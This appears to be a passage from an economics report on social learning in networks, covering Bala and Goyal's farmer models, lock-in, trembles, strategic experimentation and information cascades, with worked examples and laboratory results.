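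Simultaneous failure in the first season is only the simplest way for a society to lose the better crop. In Bala and Goyal's simulations of 100-agent societies with royal families of one to ten members, the probability of ending up with the worse action was as high as 20 per cent. Among the smaller families, this probability tended to rise with family size.

The royal family can also hinder learning when people can't see one another's results. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) show that it can prevent learning even among forward-looking agents, if no agent's initial private information is too strong. *Learning in Networks*, by Choi, Goyal and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which it was the network most likely to sustain an incorrect consensus.

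### Farmers with no neighbours in common

If the royal family is removed and the farmers on the infinite line observe only themselves and the two beside them, they adopt the better crop with certainty, so they are better off with fewer links. To explain why, Bala and Goyal call two agents *locally independent* if they observe nobody in common, counting each agent as observing herself. If we pick every third farmer along the line, any two of those picked are locally independent.

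One such farmer starts with a belief above one half. With π = 0.6, the probability that a given field's failures never outnumber its successes is 1/3. The probability that this holds for all three fields she watches is (1/3)³, or 1/27. In that case her total evidence never turns negative, however often the new crop is planted in each field, so she never gives up the crop.

Write λ for this probability. If n farmers are locally independent, their luck is independent too, and the probability that none of them has such a lucky record is (1 − λ)ⁿ. One lucky farmer is enough, because she earns 0.6 for ever and, by the equal-payoff theorem, everyone else must eventually earn the same. So

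$$P(\text{the society ends up with the worse action})\le(1-\lambda)^n$$

On a ring of 30 farmers, n is 10 and the bound on the probability of failure is 69 per cent, which is a weak guarantee. For 300 farmers the bound is about 2 per cent, and for 600 about 0.05 per cent. On the infinite line n is infinite, so the probability of failure is zero. With a royal family, no two farmers are locally independent, because everybody observes the same five. The bound is therefore almost uninformative, however large the society is.

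Bala and Goyal also simulated rings of different sizes without a royal family. The probability of failure fell quickly as the ring grew, and its logarithm fell almost exactly in a straight line, which supports the exponential form of the bound. They also take this as a sign that the bound is tight, but the actual rate of decline may be much faster than λ implies, since the argument for the bound includes only farmers for whom all three fields do well.

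A single persistent group can be enough in simulations too. In one of their simulations of the 400 farmers on a grid, the new crop succeeded 55 per cent of the time and only three farmers planted it at first. By season 25, one had given up after bad harvests, but the neighbours of the other two had started planting it. About 15 per cent of farmers had adopted the crop by season 50, 41 per cent by season 100 and nearly all by season 200. When the new crop succeeded 57 per cent of the time, adoption took about half as long.

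### Learning despite a royal family

A royal family doesn't always prevent learning. If only the farmers on one half of the infinite line observe it, the other half still contains infinitely many locally independent farmers. They find the better crop, which then spreads to the half that observes the royal family.

Very confident farmers can also keep a good crop from being abandoned. Bala and Goyal prove that an infinite society learns, even with a royal family, if its initial beliefs are so varied that for every possible state of the world there are agents arbitrarily close to certain that it is the true one. Such an agent can keep choosing the crop through almost any run of bad results. They admit that this is a strong assumption, since virtually all of the society's learning then depends on one person with the right prejudice.

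The other remedy is very convincing good news. When a harvest can only succeed or fail, one success multiplies a farmer's odds by only 3/2. But if yields follow a normal distribution, an extraordinary yield can outweigh any given amount of bad news from the royal family. In an infinite society with enough optimists who share no neighbours outside the royal family, somebody will have such a yield in the first season. If instead bad news can be arbitrarily strong, a single royal farmer can have a harvest bad enough to put everyone off.

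Optimism also helps in the model of sequential customers. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues define an optimist as someone who judges a product by the top of the range that the evidence allows, so a product with few reviews looks attractive to her. The probability of permanent failure falls exponentially as this range gets wider. A small share of optimists is enough, though the society then takes longer to gather the evidence, a delay that occurs only once.

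### What trembles change

The farmers in this model never make mistakes. Suppose instead that in one season out of a hundred, each farmer plants the crop she didn't intend to. In a locked-in society, these mistakes are accidental experiments with the new crop. Over unlimited time each farmer sees an unlimited number of them, so she learns how good the crop is. A finite society is therefore certain to recover, and so is one with a royal family. The network doesn't have to be connected, because a farmer would eventually learn the truth from her own mistakes.

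Suppose a farmer on a ring needs a surplus of two successes before she returns to the new crop. She would wait about 330 seasons on average, provided that none of the farmers she observes recovers sooner. Each trial raises her surplus by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so she needs about 10 trials. She observes three farmers, including herself, who each tremble 1 per cent of the time, which gives her 0.03 trials per season. (This and the other figures for trembles below are the report's own calculations.) Four trials are enough slightly more than half the time, but occasional long runs of failures raise the average.

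In a large society somebody will probably recover much earlier. She then plants the new crop almost every season, instead of once in a hundred, so her neighbours soon have plenty of evidence.

A royal family makes recovery faster, because everyone sees its trembles. Suppose a farmer on the line started with a belief barely above one half, then saw five royal failures, two local successes and one local failure. To recover, she needs to see four more successes than failures, which takes about 20 trials. The eight farmers she observes produce that many trembles in about 250 seasons, so she recovers in roughly that time even if nobody else recovers first.

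Payoff-sensitive mistakes also lead to recovery in this example. Even a farmer who is sure that the new crop is bad expects to lose only 0.1 by planting it, so her probability of planting it by mistake never falls to zero. That probability shrinks as she becomes more pessimistic, so recovery takes longer.

But some kinds of randomness don't prevent lock-in. The customers studied by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues may choose at random between products while the evidence leaves some doubt about which is better. They can still lock in because they stop trying a product once its reviews are clearly worse, whereas a tremble can lead a customer to try a product regardless of its reviews.

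Trembles help much more here than among conformist copiers, where the same error rate kept the better crop in only a small minority of fields. Once the farmers in this model know the truth, about 99 per cent of them plant the better crop each season, and the only remaining diversity comes from mistakes. Each farmer loses an average of 0.001 per season through these mistakes. A 1 per cent chance of permanent lock-in, in which a farmer loses 0.1 per season, would cause the same average loss in the long run.

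### Farmers who experiment on purpose

Real farmers can plant a new crop to find out how good it is, without waiting for an accident. If they did this often enough, lock-in would hardly matter. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, analyse agents who look ahead in this way and reason correctly about what their neighbours are likely to be doing.

In their model, a new technology is either good or bad, and trying it costs c per unit of time. If it is good, an agent who works on it full time succeeds at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and each success is worth x. If it is bad, she never succeeds, so a single success proves that it is good. Agents see their neighbours' successes but not their efforts or failures, and they discount future payoffs at rate r. The best plan is to experiment full time until some cutoff date and then stop if no success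 has occurred by then.

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn illustrate the model with x = 4, c = 3 and r = 1/2. A myopic agent tries the technology only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that it is good, because at that belief the expected payoff just covers the cost. A forward-looking agent without neighbours continues until her belief falls to 50 per cent, because she would also learn from a success that future work is worthwhile.

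Suppose the initial belief is 70 per cent. The myopic agent never experiments. The forward-looking agent experiments for 0.85 units of time and gives up if she has had no success by then. Foresight helps her a great deal, but a calculation from their formulas shows that she still abandons a good technology with probability 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Neighbours don't necessarily improve on this. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that the agents in a complete network together experiment exactly as much as one agent would alone. Each does a small share and leaves the rest to the others. They finish sooner, but the probability of failure is still 43 per cent, however many agents there are.

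On a line, news arrives slowly, so agents have more reason to experiment themselves. With the same numbers, each experiments for about 0.18 units of time, much less than she would alone, but total experimentation grows with the number of agents. In a ring of twenty, the probability that a good technology produces no success before everyone stops is only about 3 per cent (calculated here by treating the ring as a stretch of an infinite line). Once one agent succeeds, her neighbours resume work until they succeed too, so the news eventually reaches everyone.

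But a discovery that arrives late is worth less. If both networks are very large, the expected value to each agent, again calculated from their formulas, is about 0.80 in both the complete network and the line, compared with 0.39 for a lone agent. Agents on the line almost always find a good technology, while those in the complete network often miss it, but agents on the line are no better off because they have to wait.

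Networks between these extremes do better. For large random networks, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that total information falls as agents have more neighbours, while welfare first rises and then falls. Agents are best off when each has many neighbours who are still a negligible share of the population. Their expected value then approaches 1.2 in the example, the most that the worst-off agent can get in any network. Learning remains perfect as long as the number of neighbours grows no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of the population, about 3.2 in the example. If this limiting result applied exactly to a million agents, each could have about 45 neighbours and still learn perfectly.

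They also study networks with a small core of agents connected to everyone, while the others are connected only to the core. This resembles a royal family, but here the harm arises because the others expect to hear of any discovery through the core very soon, and so have less reason to experiment. The core's failures can't discourage them directly, because nobody sees those failures. In the example, a very large society still learns perfectly with one or two core agents, but not with four or more, because total experimentation then stays limited no matter how many agents there are.

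Whether agents experiment too little depends on what they can see. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) models players who see each other's actions but not the results. In this model, a player who experiments today can encourage the other to experiment tomorrow, and the players may experiment too much but never too little.

To prevent lock-in, agents' foresight also has to extend beyond their own choices. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins let each agent make a fixed number of decisions in a row before the next agent takes over with the full record. An agent may experiment to improve her own later choices. But once the evidence against the better option is bad enough, no agent expects to gain from experimenting within her own turn, so the next agent faces the same evidence. The society therefore still has a positive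 probability of getting stuck on the worse option, however long the turns are, provided that every trial has at least a small cost.

They suggest that such failures can't occur when agents live for ever, since each could find the best option alone, but this need not hold if agents discount the future. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, a lone agent who lives for ever still gives up on a good technology 43 per cent of the time, because she values her later payoffs too little to keep trying. She also ignores the value of her experiments to others. Because scientists in Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations do the same, encouraging unpopular and risky research can improve the whole community's results.

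## Two groups, two equally good actions

Under the equal-payoff theorem, agents who want the same thing can keep choosing two different actions only if the actions have exactly equal payoffs. Whether both actions then survive depends on who can observe members of the other group, as Bala and Goyal show in an example.

### Two villages and a boundary

Suppose farmers are choosing between clover and barley. Each crop is either good, succeeding with probability π > 1/2, or bad, succeeding with probability 1 − π. A harvest of one crop gives no information about the other. Both crops are good, but nobody knows this at the start, and each farmer plants whichever crop she thinks is more likely to be good.

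Two villages have k + 1 farmers each. Initially, everyone in the first village favours clover and everyone in the second favours barley. All farmers see every field in their own village. In each village, η *boundary farmers* also see the fields of the other village's boundary farmers. At η = 1 a single pair connects the two villages, and at η = k + 1 everyone sees every field.

Bala and Goyal prove that if

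$$k-\eta+1>\frac{\eta}{2\pi-1}$$

there is a positive probability that the first village plants clover for ever and the second plants barley for ever. With k = 9 and π = 0.75, the left side is 10 − η and the right side is 2η. The condition therefore holds for one, two or three boundary farmers on each side and fails for four.

A boundary farmer in the clover village shows why the two villages can keep growing different crops. When η = 3, she sees ten fields of clover each season, including her own, and three of barley. On average, successes outnumber failures by 5 for clover and by 1.5 for barley. She becomes more confident about both crops, but her evidence for clover grows faster. She plants whichever crop she thinks is more likely to be good, so she stays with clover. The seven farmers behind her see no barley. In the long run, the boundary farmers learn that both crops are good, while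 the others learn only about their own, even though the network is connected.

The outcome is possible, not guaranteed, because a bad run of harvests can also make one crop die out in both villages.

The condition is much stricter than it needs to be. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every barley field that the clover farmer sees across the boundary succeeds every time. This report uses a simpler argument based on average harvests. On average, the lead that a boundary farmer sees for her own village's crop grows by (k + 1 − η)(2π − 1) successes per season, which is positive for every η up to k. There is a positive probability that all twenty fields succeed for the first few seasons, which gives each village's crop a head start. A lead that is already large and grows on average will probably never disappear. Lasting diversity is therefore possible even at η = 9, when only one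 farmer in each village can't see across. It is much more fragile there, since the lead grows by 0.5 per season instead of 4.5 at η = 1.

At η = 10 the growth is zero, and Bala and Goyal prove that conformism is then certain. All farmers have the same evidence and differ only in their initial beliefs. While the records of the two crops are about equal, each village follows its initial leaning, both crops get ten trials a season, and neither tends to pull ahead. But chance eventually gives one of them, say clover, enough of a lead to convert the barley village. All twenty farmers then plant clover, and because clover is good, its lead tends to grow by 10 successes a season. A bad run may still bring barley back, but each such lead has some chance of lasting for ever, so sooner or later one does.

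Bala and Goyal simulated the cases in between with 20 agents and found that diversity became less likely as η rose, as it also did when yields followed a normal distribution. They explain that with more links, the fields seen by the two villages' boundary farmers overlap more, so these farmers tend to choose the same crop. Once a boundary farmer in the clover village plants barley, the farmers behind her see barley harvests too, and the separation breaks down.

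They also found diversity more likely when π was lower, because weaker evidence lets the villages' initial opinions survive more easily. Their sufficient condition would suggest the opposite, since at π = 0.6 it holds only for η = 1, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of how likely diversity is.

Separate villages aren't essential. In another simulation, 400 farmers on a grid chose among four crops with success rates of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. The two best crops drove out the others and then survived in separate patches. A farmer on a straight border between two patches sees six fields of her own crop and three of the other, so she is in much the same position as a boundary farmer with few links. (A farmer at the corner of a patch sees four and five, which suggests that patches should lose their corners.)

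### When people want different things

So far, everyone has valued a good harvest equally. Bala and Goyal (2001), in *Conformism and diversity under social learning*, conclude that which technologies survive depends crucially on both differences in preferences and who interacts with whom. According to their 1996 working paper, the earlier results carry over if the agents of each preference type, taken separately, form a connected network. Agents of the same type then all earn the same in the long run, though different types may take different actions.

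In an example constructed for this report, dairy farmers value a successful clover field at 1 and a successful barley field at 0.8, and brewers have the opposite values. If clover succeeds 75 per cent of the time and barley 70 per cent, a dairy farmer expects 0.75 from clover and 0.56 from barley, while a brewer expects 0.60 from clover and 0.70 from barley. Once everyone knows the success rates, the two types grow different crops, however much contact they have. But if barley succeeds only 55 per cent of the time, a brewer expects 0.55 from it, less than from clover, so everyone grows clover. With these values, the types keep different crops as long as neither crop succeeds more than 1.25 times as often as the other. If the gap is larger, everyone grows the more successful crop.

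The condition on connections matters too. Suppose three farmers are in a row, with a brewer between two dairy farmers, and each sees only the farmers next to her. The first dairy farmer grows clover. The second had bad luck with clover years ago and now grows barley. The brewer knows from the first farmer's harvests how good clover is, but still prefers barley. The second dairy farmer therefore sees only barley, and she earns 0.56 indefinitely while the first earns 0.75. The reasoning behind the equal-payoff theorem fails at the brewer because she is doing at least as well as her neighbour by her own standards, but not by the dairy farmers' standards. A direct link between the dairy farmers would fix this.

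An outsider who counted crops in that row would see diversity and might credit it all to taste, when part of it is ignorance.

Differences in taste can also help people learn. Cunha and Monte (2023), in *Diversity Fosters Learning in Environments with Experimentation and Social Learning*, study rational, long-lived agents who experiment and watch one another's actions. Such agents often stop experimenting too early, but Cunha and Monte show that if their preferences differ, they learn completely in the limit. This might happen among the farmers because someone especially fond of a crop will keep growing it after others have given up.

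In a model where people choose one after another, Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, find that diverse preferences harm learning when the network is sparse, so that each person sees few others, and help when it is dense. A dairy farmer who can see only one neighbour learns more from another dairy farmer's choice than from a brewer's. *Homophily*, the tendency of neighbours to have similar preferences, can therefore improve learning substantially in a sparse network. In a dense network, too much homophily may lead people to herd on the wrong action.

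A conformity payoff can make people with different tastes act alike. In *Integration and Diversity*, Goyal, Hernández and colleagues (2019) study people who want to coordinate but prefer different actions. In theory, everyone may settle on either action, or each group may keep its favourite. In their laboratory experiment, subjects in a complete network conformed to the action that the majority preferred. The outcome may depend heavily on the network. *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models* identifies a class of networks in which, if the population is large enough, people who favour different actions nearly always end up behaving differently, however weak their preferences. The agents in that model make payoff-sensitive mistakes.

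The wish to conform can also grow as people learn. In the model in *Conformity Concerns* (Orzach, 2024), people don't know their peers' preferences at first and infer them from their peers' decisions. As they become surer of what their peers want, they conform more, until their own decisions reveal nothing about their preferences or information, so uniform behaviour is poor evidence that they agree.

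### Would trembles end the diversity?

In the previous section, trembles freed farmers from lock-in because accidental trials gave them evidence about the crop they had abandoned. The same accidents would give the inner farmers of the clover village evidence about barley. The argument below, which is this report's own, suggests that this evidence doesn't gradually erase the difference between the villages.

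Suppose that each farmer trembles, planting the other crop by mistake, in one season out of a hundred, with k = 9, π = 0.75 and η = 3 as before. An inner farmer in the clover village sees on average 9.9 trials of clover and 0.1 of barley per season, so clover's surplus of successes grows by 4.95 and barley's by 0.05. She learns that barley is good, but she is always surer of clover. For a boundary farmer, clover's lead over barley grows by 3.43 per season instead of 3.5. In general, if farmers tremble with probability ε, the lead grows 1 − 2ε times as fast as it would without trembles.

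Trembles also hardly affect the chance of a reversal. Suppose an inner farmer sees clover as ten successes ahead and her village has so far kept to it. The probability that this lead ever disappears is at most 1 in 59,000 without trembles and at most about 1 in 45,000 with them. The clover custom therefore survives trembles, which produce about one stray field of barley in the village each decade.

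Payoff-sensitive mistakes, by contrast, erase the difference between the villages' customs because the two crops are equally good. As a farmer becomes nearly certain that both crops are good, she expects to lose almost nothing by planting the other one. Under the rule described earlier, each unit of loss divides the odds of a mistake by a fixed factor, so a mistake that loses nothing has odds of 1 to 1. Every farmer eventually plants each crop about half the time, whichever village she lives in, so both crops survive.

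The customs also need quality to have only two possible levels if they are to survive trembles. A farmer can then keep growing surer that clover is good, even when she has almost no doubt left. If the success rate could be any number between 0 and 1, a boundary farmer would instead compare two estimates that both approach 0.75. The higher estimate would depend on the luck of past harvests and would keep changing as long as both villages kept to their crops. She would therefore switch from time to time even without trembles, and with trembles the inner farmers would have the same reason to switch. Bala and Goyal's result is best read as showing that separate customs can last when people sort actions into good and bad, and less so when they keep refining their estimates.

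### What the disagreement is worth

If clover and barley are equally good and everyone values them alike, the difference between the villages leaves nobody better or worse off. When one action is worse, disagreement leaves some people worse off, but it may still be better than everyone agreeing on the worse action. Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulated both outcomes in *Learning Whom to Trust*.

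The 400 agents belong to two communities and choose between two options in each of 300 periods. The better option's probability of success is 0.10 higher. Agents learn the value of each option from their own results and their neighbours'. Their neighbours' previous choices also influence them directly, and more strongly if the neighbours were confident. An agent's confidence depends on how strongly she favours an option and how quickly she decided, so she can be confident in the worse option.

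In both simulations, the weight on neighbours' previous choices was 0.90, and Bontemps and Banerjee gave the agents an early lead in their initial opinions. The main difference was how much attention agents paid to the other community. When it received 30 per cent of their attention, both communities settled on the worse option in all 300 runs. When it received 2 per cent, the communities settled on different options in all 300 runs. (The weight on neighbours' results also differed slightly, at 0.20 and 0.25.)

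Their formula for small departures from indifference shows why the split lasts when the communities have so little contact. With these settings, the influence of neighbours' choices multiplies a lead for the same action in both communities by 1.35 each period. By this report's calculation, it multiplies a difference between the communities by 0.54 when people give 30 per cent of their attention to the other community, so the difference dies out. At 2 per cent, it multiplies the difference by about 1.30, so the difference grows.

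*Regret* is the total shortfall in expected successes compared with a population that always chooses the better option. Mean regret was 11,988 under shared error and 5,998 under lasting disagreement, out of a possible maximum of 400 × 300 × 0.10, or 12,000. It was about twice as high under shared error because about twice as many people were wrong, nearly all of them from the start. Only about 120 of the 120,000 choices in a shared-error run were right, which is fewer than a third of the number made in the first period alone.

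Permanent disagreement guards against shared error, but it always brings half the maximum loss. Close contact brings nearly the maximum loss if the population settles on the worse option and little if it settles on the better one. On those figures, separation is better only if close contact would lead to shared error more than half the time. It did so with the early lead that Bontemps and Banerjee imposed. In a robustness check with strong influence but no such lead, the population settled on the worse option in only 12 per cent of runs. If it settled on the better option in the remaining runs, the average loss would be far below that of permanent disagreement.

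Populations can also avoid shared error without being separated. With the settings that produced shared error, agents who ignored their neighbours had a mean regret of about 4,800, less than that of the divided population. When Bontemps and Banerjee varied the strength of influence in a smaller population of 160, moderate weights on neighbours' choices, from about 0.27 to 0.53, mostly led both communities to the better option, whether the communities paid each other much attention or almost none.

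## Herds that see choices but not results

Apple trees take years to bear, so a farmer deciding which variety to plant can see her neighbours' young orchards but not their harvests. These farmers can settle on the worse variety even when they have plenty of evidence between them, because most of it never shows in anyone's choice.

### When copying takes over

In the standard model, published by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in 1992, agents take turns making a single choice each, and they see all earlier choices. Suppose a new variety is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer has a few trial trees, which give her a private signal that is right two times in three. A signal for the new variety doubles her odds that it is better, and a signal against it halves them. Planting the better variety is worth one unit, and planting the worse one is worth nothing. A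 farmer who is indifferent tosses a coin.

Ann goes first and follows her signal. Say she plants the new variety. If Ben's signal also favours it, he plants it too. If not, his signal and Ann's cancel, and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Carol then sees two orchards of the new variety. Ann's choice doubles Carol's odds. Ben's choice is weaker evidence, since he may have tossed a coin. Once Ann has planted the new variety, he does so with probability 5/6 if it is better and 2/3 if it is worse, a likelihood ratio of 5/4. Carol's odds are therefore 2.5 before she looks at her own trees, and an unfavourable signal would only lower them to 1.25. She plants the new variety whatever her signal. Her choice reveals nothing, so the next farmer faces the same odds and does the same, and so does everybody after that. (If Ben had planted the old variety, Carol would know that his signal contradicted Ann's,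 and she would start afresh.)

Ann and Ben are both right with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. If they differ, the next two farmers face the same chances again. So

$$P(\text{the herd is wrong})=\frac{2/9}{5/9+2/9}=\frac{2}{7}$$

A farmer who ignored everyone else would be wrong one time in three. Copying lowers the error rate only to 29 per cent, however many farmers there are, but farmers who could inspect one another's trial trees would eventually make no mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that copying achieves less than half of this potential gain at any signal quality, and here it achieves a seventh. Herds also form quickly. The chance that ten farmers choose without starting one is about 1 in 1,800.

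The odds in favour of the herd's choice never rise above 2.5, even after a thousand farmers have made it. If an agricultural office then published one unfavourable signal of ordinary quality, the odds would fall to 1.25, and the next farmer with an unfavourable signal of her own would plant the old variety.

Better information can make a herd more likely to be wrong. If everyone knows that Ann's signal is slightly more accurate than the others', Ben copies her even when his own signal disagrees. Everybody then relies on Ann's signal, and the herd is wrong almost one time in three. An error of judgement can make a herd less likely to be wrong. If Ben slightly overrates his own signal and always follows it, and the others know this, his choice fully reveals his signal. The chance of a wrong herd then falls from 2/7 (29 per cent) to 5/21 (24 per cent).

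### Stronger signals and finer choices

Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that wrong herds can't last if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be. For example, suppose one farmer in a thousand has worked at a research station and knows for certain which variety is better. Ordinary farmers in a wrong herd keep copying, but eventually one of these experts plants the other variety. Only an expert would do that, so everyone after her switches. A wrong herd lasts for about a thousand farmers on average.

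If signals can be arbitrarily strong, somebody will eventually have one that outweighs the odds the herd has built up, even if no signal is ever conclusive. The others can infer from her departure that she had such a signal. This can't happen with trial trees that are right two times in three, because each farmer's evidence can at most halve the odds.

Finer choices can also help. If each farmer divides her land between the varieties in proportion to her confidence, even a weak signal slightly changes what she plants, and the next farmer can infer the signal from her planting. But a continuous range of choices is not always enough. In a model that Abhijit Banerjee published in 1992, agents may choose any number between 0 and 1, but only the exact right number earns a reward. An agent gains nothing by choosing a number merely close to a predecessor's, so she copies it exactly, and herds still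 form on wrong numbers.

### Mistakes that inform and mistakes that don't

Suppose each farmer has a one-in-twenty chance of planting the variety she didn't intend, and everyone knows this. In a herd, farmers mean to plant the new variety whatever their signals, so a farmer is equally likely to plant the old one by mistake whether her signal is favourable or unfavourable. An orchard of the old variety therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the herd continues. In the Bala–Goyal model, the same mistake would have been useful because neighbours would have seen the harvest.

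Such trembles have a small effect before the herd forms. Since Ann may have slipped, her choice is slightly weaker evidence than Ben's own signal, so he follows his signal instead of tossing a coin. Rogers (2006), in *Learning and Status in Social Networks*, calculates that with trembles of 5 per cent, belief in the herd's choice stops rising at 78 per cent. The herd is therefore wrong 22 per cent of the time instead of 29, but once it has formed, no number of further trembles can correct it.

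Payoff-sensitive mistakes work differently. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, use a model called *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people make such mistakes and allow for the mistakes of others. If a farmer's belief that the new variety is better is π after she has looked at her own signal, then

$$P(\text{she plants the new variety})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(2\pi-1)}}$$

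The term 2π − 1 is her expected gain from planting the new variety instead of the old. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows her mistakes disappear.

Suppose the odds in a herd's favour are 2.5 and λ is 6, which is close to the value Goeree and colleagues estimated for this model. A farmer whose signal agrees with the herd would lose 0.67 by departing from it, and does so 1.8 per cent of the time. A farmer whose signal disagrees would lose only 0.11, and departs 34 per cent of the time. Someone who departs therefore probably had a contrary signal. The formula implies that her departure divides the odds in the herd's favour by 1.86, nearly as much as if she had shown everyone an unfavourable signal. Each farmer who stays with the herd raises the odds by a factor of 1.14.

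Goeree and colleagues prove that public belief then converges to the truth with certainty. Like any Bayesian's belief, it must settle somewhere, but it can't settle strictly between 0 and 1, because every further choice would still be informative and move it. It also can't become certain of something false, since a Bayesian who is 99.9 per cent sure is wrong only one time in a thousand.

Correction can be slow, though. Once the odds in favour of a herd reach 100 to 1, everybody expects to lose so much by departing from it that a contrary signal makes a departure only 1.19 times as likely. A departure then divides the odds by 1.06, so it is hardly more informative than a random mistake. But herds that inspire this much confidence are seldom wrong.

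Differences in taste can have the same effect as these mistakes. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers show in *Social learning with private and common values* that, under weak conditions, a long enough sequence of choices reveals the truth when each person also has a private preference among the actions.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Goeree and colleagues tested the model on students at Caltech and UCLA, who had to guess which of two urns a die roll had selected. Each urn held nine balls. In one version, one urn had five blue balls and four red, and the other had five red and four blue, so the colour of a single ball matched the majority in the selected urn with probability 5/9. In the other version the split was 6 to 3, which raised the probability to 6/9. Each student privately drew one ball, and then the students guessed in random order while everyone watched the guesses appear on a screen. They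 earned $1.00 for a right guess and $0.10 for a wrong one.

Earlier experiments used sequences of about six people, too short to tell a lasting cascade from a temporary one. These experiments used sequences of 20 or 40 people. The researchers counted a cascade as starting when one urn led by two guesses, and as broken when somebody guessed the other urn. A break reduced the lead to one, and a new cascade started when either urn next led by two.

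| Signal quality | People in sequence | Sequences | Sequences with an unbroken cascade | Cascades per sequence | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Only 25 of the 322 sequences contained one cascade that lasted to the end, whereas almost all of them would have if people had made no mistakes. The longer a cascade had lasted, the less likely the next person was to break it, as the model predicts.

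The breaks were informative, because most came from people whose own ball contradicted the cascade. Rogers, whose thesis reproduces the study, counts 898 such breaks out of 1,081. People whose ball contradicted the cascade broke it 37 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those whose ball agreed with it. The next person to guess after a break followed the breaker about a third of the time. The rate was 56 per cent when that person's own ball also contradicted the cascade and 10 per cent when it did not.

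The evidence that cascades corrected themselves is less clear-cut than the title suggests. Of the 369 wrong cascades that broke and were followed by another, 66 (18 per cent) gave way to a right one, and the rest re-formed on the same wrong urn. (Rogers gives 21 per cent, the average of the rates in the four versions.) But right cascades turned into wrong ones only 39 times in 637 (6 per cent), so wrong cascades slowly became less common. The first cascade in a sequence was wrong 35 per cent of the time, and the last 27 per cent. Full correction is an extrapolation from the fitted model, which predicts that people would eventually guess right 99 per cent of the time.

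The experiment also doesn't settle which kind of error was responsible. Participants gave their own ball far too much weight, as if they had drawn about two and a half balls of that colour, and allowing for this greatly improved the model's fit. Another model, in which some people guess at random and others allow for that to varying degrees, fitted the data about as well as a model with payoff-sensitive mistakes alone. In all these models, people are more likely to leave the crowd when their own evidence contradicts it, so others can learn from departures.

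### Neighbours who keep choosing

If each farmer plants another row of trees every year, still long before the first fruit, she sees only what her neighbours plant, but she can learn from how they respond to one another. The supplement to *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2015) describes a model in which each agent receives only one private signal, at the start, remembers everything it has seen, and cares about future payoffs.

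Large networks of this kind almost always settle on the right action if they meet two conditions. Nobody observes more than some fixed number of others, and whenever one agent observes another, information can also travel back from the observer to the observed within a fixed number of links. Roughly, the reason is that two farmers who live far apart base their choices on almost entirely separate signals, yet in the long run they must agree, and they can do so reliably only if each is almost always right.

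A royal family violates the condition on information travelling back. Suppose five royal farmers observe one another, and everyone else observes them as well as the two farmers next door. One royal farmer also observes a single ordinary farmer, so the network is connected, but the family gets information from most of the others only through a very long chain. If signals are right two times in three, all five royal signals are wrong with probability 1/243. When that happens, an ordinary farmer sees five choices for the wrong variety and at most three signals for the right one, counting her own, so if she is myopic she copies the family. Everyone plants the wrong variety in the second year. They could all have predicted this, so they learn nothing from it and never change. The probability is still 1/243 however many farmers there are.

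Mossel and colleagues also construct a network in which patience prevents learning. Each of the people observes only a king, who observes all of them, so information does travel back, but the king has an unlimited number of neighbours. He also observes a regent, who observes a bureaucracy of fixed size. In one equilibrium, the people all begin with the same action regardless of their signals. They do this to learn the bureaucracy's opinion, because the king would stop passing on what he learns if any of them acted differently. Their own signals are therefore never revealed, and society is only as reliable as its bureaucracy, even if there are millions of people. Myopic agents, who wouldn't wait for the king's information, learn the truth on the same network.

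Memory also matters. *Bayesian Social Learning with Local Interactions* (Guarino and Ianni, 2010) models agents who live along an endless line and reconsider their choices at random times. They see only what their two neighbours are doing at that moment and remember nothing earlier. If their signals are equally accurate, the best rule is to switch only when both neighbours take the other action. Two adjacent farmers who have planted the same variety will therefore never change, whether they are right or wrong.

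If signals are right two times in three, the probability that a farmer and at least one neighbour both start out wrong is 1/3 × 5/9, so at least 18.5 per cent of farmers stay wrong for ever. The same rule has the same effect on a ring, and in a ring of twenty farmers the chance that some adjacent pair starts out wrong is about 85 per cent. Both choices persist because a farmer on the border between two groups sees one neighbour making each choice but cannot see whose harvest is better.

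Trembles would not help these farmers find the better variety. If a border farmer slips, she adopts the neighbouring group's variety and has no reason to switch back, so the border moves one place. Borders then wander at random and disappear when they meet. On a small ring with rare slips, the farmers would usually all grow the same variety, but in the long run it would be the worse one half the time, because their rule treats both varieties alike and the slips gradually erase the information from the original signals.

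Guarino and Ianni find a better outcome when some farmers know which variety is right and the others know that they don't. The uninformed farmers each copy a random neighbour, as in the voter model. Every copied choice can be traced back from neighbour to neighbour to an informed farmer, so everyone eventually plants the right variety.

### A limit on the speed of learning

If private signals keep arriving every year, each farmer could learn the truth from her own signals alone, so nobody stays wrong for ever. A network can still change how fast they learn. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, measure this speed by a rate r, where the chance of a mistake in period t falls roughly as $e^{-rt}$. A group of n agents who shared all their signals would learn n times as fast as one agent alone.

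Agents who see only actions fall far short of this. Suppose each yearly signal is right nine times in ten. A lone agent's chance of a mistake eventually falls by about 40 per cent a year. Huang and colleagues prove that members of a connected network can't learn more than ten times as fast as a lone agent. In a society of 1,000, at least 99 per cent of the information in the private signals is lost, whatever the shape of the network and however patient the agents are.

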